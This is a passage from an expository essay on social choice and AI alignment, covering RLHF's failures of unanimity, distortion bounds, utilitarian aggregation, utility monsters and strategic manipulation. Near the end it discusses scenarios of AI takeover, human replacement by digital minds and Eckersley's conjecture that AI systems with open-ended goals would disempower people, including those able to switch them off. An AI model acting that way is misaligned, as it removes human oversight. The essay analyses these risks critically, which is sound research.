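Under mild conditions, Ge and colleagues' theorem covers the Bradley–Terry fit and every other fit that minimises a convex penalty for errors. The failure can occur even when every annotator has ranked every response. But the proof uses two almost identical responses, and in this model people care very little about such small differences. When some comparisons are rare, as in the example, the losses could be larger.

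A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail with only three annotators and two features, even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or a simple neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. Their construction needs more responses for more flexible models, such as 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to the much larger networks in use.

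Researchers have proposed several remedies. Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on pairwise victories that always respects unanimity. They also proved that no linear reward based only on the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee unanimity, so their rule needs more information. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of fit but change the data. If comparisons have equal length and evenly cover all directions in the space of features, a linear reward respects unanimity even for responses it has never scored, provided that at least two annotators differ. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to get even coverage. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produced fewer violations of unanimity and of majority preference than the standard fit, on both artificial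 and real data.

Thousands of annotators rarely all agree, so these failures may matter little when each annotator counts as a voter. Hollender and Kraiczy think they matter more when developers work from written principles. The AI company Anthropic asked annotators to judge responses by their helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its later method, Constitutional AI, uses a written set of principles to guide comparisons. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each count as a voter, all three will often favor the same response. A rule that violates this unanimous preference can give the higher reward to a less helpful and more toxic response. Written principles also require aggregation. As Halpern and colleagues point out, somebody has to combine different views about what the principles should be, and somebody or something has to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

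### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even with a perfect fit, developers could not determine which response has the highest total utility. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and someone who values *y* more than *z* by an amount *t* picks *y* with probability σ(η*t*), where η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At η = 10, people pick the better response 73% of the time when it is better by 0.1, and 99% of the time when it is better by 0.5. As η grows, people's choices come closer to showing only which response they prefer, and not by how much.

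For example, two groups of annotators might both have η = 10. In the first group, everyone values *y* more than *z* by 0.034. In the second, 80% value *y* more by 0.1, while the other 20% value *z* more by 1. Both groups pick *y* in 58.5% of comparisons, but the average utility of *y* is 0.034 higher than that of *z* in the first group and 0.12 lower in the second. If each annotator makes one comparison, the developers cannot tell which group they have, however many annotators they recruit.

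The problem arises because σ is curved. If the chance of picking *y* rose linearly with the difference in utility, the share of votes for *y* would show the average difference. Because the curve flattens, someone with ten times as much at stake is only slightly more likely to pick their preferred response.

More information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Developers could then aim for the highest total or a more equal distribution. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

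### How much utility can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the loss can get by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method obtains. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people get on average only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

An example with two responses shows where such a loss comes from. Suppose η is 10 and 31 people out of 100 get a utility of 1 from *y* and 0 from *z*. The other 69 get 0 from *y* and 0.1 from *z*. Nearly all of the 31 choose *y*, but the 69 choose *z* 73% of the time, so *z* gets 50.4% of all choices. Training therefore favours *z*, even though the average utility of *y* is about 4.5 times as high (0.31 compared with 0.069).

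More generally, people with a tiny stake *t* in *z* pick it with probability about ½ + η*t*/4, so they can outvote a minority about η*t*/2 times as large as their own group, even if everyone in the minority has a stake of 1. The minority then loses η/2 times as much as the majority gains. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 for large η.

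RLHF can do worse when there are more than two responses. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². For η = 10, RLHF might obtain only about a tenth of the achievable utility in a bad case, while the best possible method would always obtain at least about a fifth. The upper limit contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a precise figure.

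One method that reaches the optimum is Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model. It looks for a mixture of responses such that people would prefer a response drawn from any other mixture at most half the time. If one answer wins every pairwise majority vote, as the blunt answer does, the method always gives it. In the neighbours' case, it would choose the large park, the library and the pool with probability one-third each, and never the small park.

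The difference between the two methods grows when the trained model must stay close to the original, as it normally must. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model that stays within the same distance. Nash learning's distortion remains about η/2. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it has no limit if the developers' choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated.

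Nash learning still makes the wrong choice in the example with 31 and 69 people, because *z* wins the majority vote. Its guarantee is the best available from such data, but it can still leave a minority with a great deal at stake unprotected. All these figures are for the worst possible population, so they do not predict the loss from an ordinary chatbot.

### Four sets of real choices

Experiments in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* give some idea of ordinary losses. They use people's choices between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between chatbot responses, and between groups of people in trolley problems, where a vehicle will kill one group or the other. The paper estimates how much weight each person's choices give to features such as a patient's years of waiting. It then calculates how much everyone would gain, compared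 with deciding at random, if an AI made the choices by various rules.

One of these rules, random dictatorship, settles each case the way a randomly chosen participant would. The table shows how much of the gain under the best utilitarian rule random dictatorship loses, how lopsided the votes were, and how often the estimated preferences correctly predicted choices held back for testing.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
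|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are largest where people disagree most. In theory, the random dictatorship could lose almost everything if a few people cared intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly preferred the opposite. None of the four datasets has this pattern. The trolley figure is the least reliable, since the estimates predict only 60% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The food figure comes from only 19 people.

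These losses are also relevant to RLHF because the paper proves that it has the same effect on each person's welfare as a random dictatorship under four conditions: annotators always pick what they prefer, each has the same share of the labels on every question, the training questions resemble those in use, and the AI picks each option with the probability that option's reward implies. When annotators are less consistent, RLHF lets them gain influence by exaggerating. Someone with a slight preference can pick the same side every time, as if they felt strongly about it.

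In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, RLHF, random dictatorship and the utilitarian rule each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Adding a minimum for each person to the utilitarian rule prevented this. Raising the minimum reduced the average gain, mainly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with most others'.

### How far is this from catastrophe?

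The evidence so far consists of theorems and calculations from recorded choices. It shows that current training methods can neglect strong preferences and sometimes go against unanimous ones, but it does not document harm from a deployed system. RLHF mostly ranks text. If a chatbot's answer is too cautious for 60% of its users, they can ask again or use another chatbot. An answer often affects only the person who asked, so there may be no need to compromise between users. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate reward for each group or adapt it to each user, though these methods may reinforce what people already believe.

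A reward learned in this way is more dangerous if a system uses it to choose actions that affect everyone. Suppose an AI manages a town's water supply, and every resident values full service at 1, slightly reduced service at 0.9 and poisoned water at 0. Annotators compare these outcomes in pairs and always pick the better one. Their choices show the order of the outcomes but not how far apart their values are, and a standard fit with a penalty on large rewards will space the three evenly, say at 2, 1 and 0.

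The AI then must choose between guaranteed reduced service and a repair with a 60% chance of full service and a 40% chance of poisoning the water. The repair has an expected reward of 1.2 and reduced service has a reward of 1, so the AI attempts the repair. Every resident would have preferred reduced service, which is worth 0.9 to them, to the repair, which is worth 0.6. This is the unanimous harm Mennen warned about, and it comes from treating scores based on comparisons as if they were VNM utilities.

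Annotators could prevent this particular mistake by comparing the plans as well as the outcomes, since they would all reject the repair. But if only a handful of the comparisons involved risky plans, the fitted reward model could still contradict their unanimous judgment, as it did with the clearer and less detailed response.

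## Would a utilitarian AI be safer?

The AI would not have gambled with the town's water if it had known the residents' VNM utilities, because the residents all agreed. When people disagree, an AI that maximises a weighted sum also has to put their utilities on a common scale, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide one. Comparisons between people enter his result through the weights, as Hall and colleagues note, so whoever sets the weights decides whose interests prevail.

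### Choosing a common scale

Suppose an AI has to choose a river crossing for Mina and Noah. The table shows the most that each would pay for each crossing rather than have none. Both are risk-neutral for sums of this size, so the dollar amounts are also VNM utilities. The last three columns rescale each person's numbers so that having no crossing is worth 0 and their favourite crossing is worth 1.

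| Crossing | Mina ($) | Noah ($) | Total ($) | Mina, rescaled | Noah, rescaled | Total, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ferry | 7,000 | 600 | 7,600 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Tunnel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Two utilitarian AIs with the same information about what Mina and Noah prefer can make different choices. One that adds up dollars builds the bridge, while one that adds up the rescaled numbers, a method called relative utilitarianism, runs the ferry.

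Comparing what people offer to pay can mislead the AI, since Mina may offer more only because she is richer. Rescaling can mislead it too, since Noah may hardly care about crossing the river and would still get as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on it. The AI cannot tell from their choices between lotteries which of these is true.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out which scales could count as common ones. They call people's utilities comparable if there is some good, real or abstract, of which an extra amount always raises everyone's utility by the same number. For Mina and Noah, in the dollar columns, that good is money. Several such units may exist for the same preferences, and the sum will generally rank options differently depending on which unit is used. When people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, only three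 kinds of total pass the test, along with simple combinations of them: the sum of VNM utilities, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product, which is a sum of logarithms. Choosing among these takes a further economic or moral reason.

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) points out that when people care about each other, rescaling makes the comparison between two people depend on how much a third cares about others. The comparison can also depend on how much the two people themselves care about others. Suppose Olga cares only about herself, while Pavel cares equally about Olga and himself. On a scale from 0 to 1, a benefit to Olga is worth 1 to her and 0.5 to Pavel, and a benefit to Pavel is worth 0.5 to him and nothing to Olga. When the AI adds these values, it counts Olga's benefit three times as much as Pavel's because she is selfish.

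The same paper warns that when comparisons between people come from their feelings about each other, society inherits their prejudices. A utilitarian sum can also reflect prejudices, whatever scale is used to compare people. If 1,000 people would each gain 0.002 from the eviction of a neighbour they dislike, and the neighbour would lose 1, the total rises by 1, so the AI evicts the neighbour. A designer could remove hostile preferences before adding up the rest, but would then have to decide which preferences are hostile.

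### Utility monsters

Utility monsters such as Garrabrant's Cookie Monster have been only a thought experiment for decades, but AI might make them real. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call digital minds of this kind "super-beneficiaries" and argue that in the long run total well-being would be much greater in a world populated by them. They also describe a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

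Setting aside 0.01% of resources for humans seems to sacrifice little from a utilitarian point of view. If the super-beneficiaries' utility is proportional to their resources, they lose only 0.01% of it. With diminishing returns, the compromise may not reduce total utility at all. Suppose humans' total utility is the square root of their share of resources, and the super-beneficiaries' is 100 times the square root of theirs. The sum is then largest when the ratio of their shares is 1 to 100², which is almost exactly 0.01% to 99.99%.

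Whether humans could live well on such a share depends on how much there is to divide. A ten-thousandth of a galaxy's resources would make them immensely wealthy, but nearly everyone would starve on a ten-thousandth of what people use today.

Relative utilitarianism prevents a single utility monster from dominating the total, because nobody can add more than 1 to it. It does not prevent a large group from dominating. If AIs count and somebody makes 80 billion of them, the eight billion humans have only about 9% of the weight.

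### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published in September 2026, argues that utilitarian beliefs at AI companies endanger humanity. It claims that many people who develop AI lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If AIs become sentient, they may be happier and far more numerous than humans, so replacing us with them might maximise that total.

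Utilitarians could bring about this outcome without wanting it. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of AI. A utilitarian might consider this decision a terrible loss for future AIs and release systems capable of taking over, despite some risk of human extinction.

The AI Frontiers essay's evidence about the companies is thin. It relies largely on personal and professional ties between their staff and effective altruism, a movement for doing good that has utilitarian leanings. It also cites Andrew Critch, who worked with Russell on the problem of bets between people with different beliefs. Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, and it gives no example of a company training an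 AI to maximise total well-being.

Mennen's argument supports maximising a weighted sum of the preferences of a fixed list of people, whatever those preferences are, rather than total well-being. Suppose the list contains everyone now alive, and each of them would rather humanity survived than were replaced by blissful AIs. Then every sum with positive weights ranks survival higher, however much pleasure the AIs would feel. An AI that maximises total well-being could choose replacement anyway. That would be a disaster for everyone now alive, caused by a rule that most people call utilitarian.

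Some of the essay's points still apply to a fixed list. If the list includes AIs, one of them may be a utility monster. A small group of developers would choose the list and the weights, and the public might reject both. A sum also lets many small gains outweigh the loss of lives. Suppose a project gives eight billion people 0.001 units of utility each and kills a million others, who lose 1 unit each. The gains total eight million and the losses one million, so the AI goes ahead with the project.

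The essay recommends Eigenism, a theory on which each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. An AI that gave people fixed weights on this basis would still maximise a weighted sum. It would favour humans over AIs only if humans had larger weights, and an AI might well be more closely connected to its own copies than to any human.

### Exaggeration and strategic voting

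So far Mina and Noah have told the AI the truth. If it adds up the dollar amounts people claim, and nobody has to pay, either of them can win by naming a large enough number. Rescaling prevents that, but subtler lies can still work. Noah prefers the tunnel to the ferry. If he claims the ferry is worth nothing to him, the ferry's rescaled total falls from 1.3 to 0.7, and the tunnel wins with 1.1.

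Mina can do the same by claiming that only the bridge is of any use to her. If both lie, the bridge and the tunnel tie at 1 and the ferry scores 0. If the AI then tosses a coin, Mina's true expected utility is 0.55 and Noah's is 0.5. The ferry would have given them 0.7 and 0.6, so both expect to do worse even though the AI followed a utilitarian rule exactly.

Voting rules have a similar weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and the rule never uses chance, then either one person dictates the result or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. In the example of the neighbours choosing a park, the large park beat the library by 6 points to 5 under the Borda rule. Dev ranked the pool first, the library second and the large park third. If he instead puts the library first and the large park last, the library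 wins by 6 to 5. Dev gains 1 unit of utility, but the total for the three neighbours falls from 27 to 19.

Choosing by random ballot removes the reason to lie, but it can miss a compromise that everyone prefers. An AI could also infer utilities from people's behavior instead of asking them. People who know this may act as if they care more than they do. Charging people for influence would discourage exaggeration, but it would again give the rich an advantage.

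### Changing who counts

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes forms of manipulation more severe than lying about one's preferences. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 from plan A, and 40 others would each gain 2 from plan B. The totals are 60 and 80, so a utilitarian AI chooses B. A's supporters can reverse this by killing 11 of the 40. If AIs count as people, they can instead run 21 copies of a program that wants A as much as they do.

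Baum describes how this might happen between states. One country spends its money on AI research and another on weapons. The first builds an extremely powerful AI that follows the values of all living humans, and the second then kills everyone in the first, so that the AI follows the values of the attackers. Such an attack could look worthwhile to a government that expected the AI to control the future. Governments could also discourage some groups from taking part, try to change their birth rates, or force them to assimilate.

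Teaching ethics also changes people's values, and Baum considers that good. Telling good influence from bad therefore requires a moral standard that does not come from adding up society's values. Most of these methods would work against both an AI that counts votes and one that adds utilities.

A utilitarian AI may have similar incentives. If it maximises the satisfaction of whoever exists, it can raise the total by creating people who are easy to please or by making existing people want less. Mennen's assumption of a fixed population with fixed preferences removes this incentive. If the AI always uses the utilities people had on a certain date, it gains nothing by changing their minds later or by killing anyone who wanted to live.

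But fixing the date makes it more tempting to manipulate the population before then, and earlier violence has already affected who would be on the list. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhuman life and future generations. They would be a larger share of humanity if others had not killed so many of them. Anyone born after the date counts only as far as the people on the list care about them, and people on the list who later change their minds are still bound by their former preferences.

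### When utilities have no upper limit

An AI that counts everyone who might ever exist has a further problem, because its total may have no upper limit. Suppose a project will create 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. As in the St Petersburg game, each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of lives, so the expected number is infinite even though the actual number is certain to be finite.

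Suppose the AI learns how many lives the project will create. Any number it learns will be finite, so it would pay $100 to exchange the result for a fresh run of the same project. Before learning the number, it had no reason to make that exchange, because the two runs were equally good. If it can predict its own behaviour, it will pay $50 not to learn the number, since that is cheaper than paying $100 afterwards.

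The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue that unbounded utilities violate a natural extension of the independence axiom to infinitely many possibilities. Every possible result of the project is worse than a fresh run, yet the project as a whole is no worse than a fresh run. Anyone who defends a weighted sum by arguing that a trader can exploit agents who violate independence has to explain why the same argument does not count against an unbounded sum.

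Zachary Goodsell has proved that three principles conflict when populations can be arbitrarily large. The first, which extends Harsanyi's indifference condition, is that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chances in both. The second is that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. The third is that one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. The proof's only other assumption is that adding two people to some population would make it better or worse.

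A utilitarian can reasonably reply that no AI will ever face a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, and that these results are also problems for many rival theories. But if problems in far-fetched cases don't matter much, defenders of other rules can say the same when their rules violate unanimity only in such cases.

Large finite numbers can be dangerous too. An AI that adds up happy lives without limit would risk the survival of eight billion people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10³⁰ happy lives, because the expected gain is 10¹⁸ lives. If the AI instead counts a fixed list of people and scores each from 0 to 1, the total cannot exceed the number of people on the list. If most of them value their present lives at, say, 0.7, the AI will refuse the gamble.

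### Should a powerful AI have a utility function at all?

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, because no complete ranking of possible populations agrees with all of our strong moral judgments. He draws on several theorems to this effect by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them works roughly as follows, where higher numbers mean better lives and anything above 0 is worth living.

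| Population | Why it seems at least as good as the one before |
|---|---|
| 1 million people at 100 | (start) |
| 1 million at 101 and 100 million at 1 | The original people gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| 101 million at 2 | Everyone is equal, and the total is slightly higher |
| 101 million at 3 | Everyone is better off |

The last population must therefore be better than the first. But many people believe that no number of lives barely worth living could be better than a million excellent ones, so at least one of the four judgments must be rejected. An AI that maximises total well-being rejects the judgment about excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these choices into an AI while people disagree so deeply about them.

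He proposes leaving some comparisons undecided. The AI has to leave at least two of the four undecided, because any three would settle the fourth by transitivity. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%. At least one judgment therefore has a 25% chance or more of being violated. In a cycle of *n* + 1 judgments, at least one has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) or more.

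An undecided AI still has to do something, whether that is waiting, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option or asking a human. Eckersley suggests, among other policies, that the AI take the action most likely to be best only if it beats the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask a human. He admits that none of these policies is ideal. An AI that averaged over the possible rankings to get a single score would again have a utility function.

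Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof. The exception may also be large, since people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly any objective it might have.

A sum over a fixed list of people never has to compare populations of different sizes, so the theorem in the table does not affect it directly. The theorem still affects any powerful AI indirectly, because the AI's decisions will change who is born. If the AI uses a fixed list, those decisions depend on what the listed people happen to want for future generations. Eckersley mentions the worry that pooling only existing people's preferences could lead to a "dictatorship of the present".

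### Decisions that no rule can make

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that designers must settle three questions before an AI can follow society's values: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers cannot leave these questions to the AI, because an AI that asked society who should count would first need to know whom to ask. In the United States, for example, men had to vote to let women vote.

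How people's preferences are measured can by itself determine what a powerful AI does. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the yearly rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, an AI would count 1,000 deaths fifty years from now as about 22,000 deaths today, while at an infinite rate it would ignore them. Even one person can give conflicting answers. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach a car one thing if it watches her drive and another if it asks how she thinks she should drive.

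Extrapolating people's preferences, as Yudkowsky proposed, does not clearly help. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum guesses that Benatar did not want this before he thought about it, and suspects that common sense would have guided him better.

Baum's example of the problem of combining views is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from everyone who talked to it. People who frequently wrote to it had more influence than those who didn't, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Counting each person once would have been better in Tay's case, but the same principle would let AIs outvote humans if each copy of an AI counted as a person.

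Adding up preferences is also a problem when people hold values they refuse to trade. Suppose one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another thinks nobody may ever restrict driving. An AI that measures the strength of these preferences may find that both are infinite, in which case it cannot add them up. It could treat all preferences as finite, but that would misrepresent what these people believe.

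Baum concludes that these decisions may matter more than whether an AI follows society's values or a theory its designers picked. None of this favours maximin or voting over a sum, but it means an AI can satisfy every condition of Harsanyi's theorem and still cause a catastrophe. If its sum leaves out animals or future people, the AI may ruin their lives without lowering the total.

### Limits and guarantees

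Several changes would make a utilitarian AI less dangerous. The simplest is to limit each person's utility to a scale from 0 to 1, which prevents infinite expected utilities if the list of people is fixed. But mild preferences can then count as much as desperate ones, as they might for Noah.

Putting the limit on the total instead would be a mistake. Suppose an AI scores a total utility of *T* as *T*/(*T* + 1,000), so that the score never reaches 1. It can either give 1,000 people a utility of 1 each or take a gamble with an even chance of giving everyone 3 or everyone 0. The certain option scores 0.5, and the gamble scores half of 0.75, or 0.375. The AI therefore turns down the gamble, even though it would give each person a higher expected utility of 1.5. The limit has turned a utilitarian AI into the kind Mennen warned about.

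A guaranteed minimum for each person protects people from utility monsters and from large numbers of small gains. The 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise serves this purpose. AI Frontiers objects that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee humans that share. The protection also depends on how the designers define the minimum. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a minimum expected utility of 0.9 allows a 10% risk that everyone dies. A minimum that must hold in every possible outcome would forbid almost any action, since nearly everything carries some risk of death.

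Designers could set a maximum probability of disaster between these extremes, but the AI would have to apply that limit to all its decisions together. If it took a thousand independent risks, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

Designers could also constrain the sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, that copyright holders could have a veto over an AI that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the results. They distinguish the goal we want an AI's decisions to serve from the procedure it follows. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as the goal may still get better results by giving extra weight to the people most exposed to a harm, who often know most about it. But a veto can protect a minor interest while greatly harming other people, and two vetoes can conflict.

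### Agreement in place of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single AI system could optimise humanity's combined preferences, since it would have to infer what billions of people want and plan production for all of them. They also fear that whoever built it would impose their own values. They favour many AI systems, each following negotiated standards suited to its job. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others.

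This approach doesn't require people to agree on a scale for comparing their utilities. Enemies can accept the same traffic laws for different reasons. It also doesn't depend on a developer who cares equally about everyone, because self-interested companies and states may benefit from common rules. An AI that only has to follow a limited set of rules needs to know much less about each person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer three answers for cases where people cannot agree. AI systems could follow the norms that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. If a system could seriously harm outsiders, failing to agree is dangerous, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least settle on minimum safety standards.

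The hypothetical agreement is the weakest of these answers. To work out what people would have agreed to, an AI has to assume what each of them would have had without an agreement, and the result depends heavily on that assumption, as Hugo's threat to wreck Gita's property showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the starting point to be fair, but people disagree about what is fair. Future generations and animals cannot negotiate, so someone has to speak for them, which again raises Baum's question of who counts.

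Separate rules for separate systems can also leave everyone worse off, as the separate lotteries for the two medicines did. Suppose one negotiated standard governs an AI that runs hospitals and another governs an AI that runs housing. Each standard may be a fair compromise, even though everyone would rather give way on one to get what they want on the other. People could avoid this by negotiating both standards together. But the more areas they negotiate together, the more they have to decide how much one person's loss in one area counts against another person's gain elsewhere.
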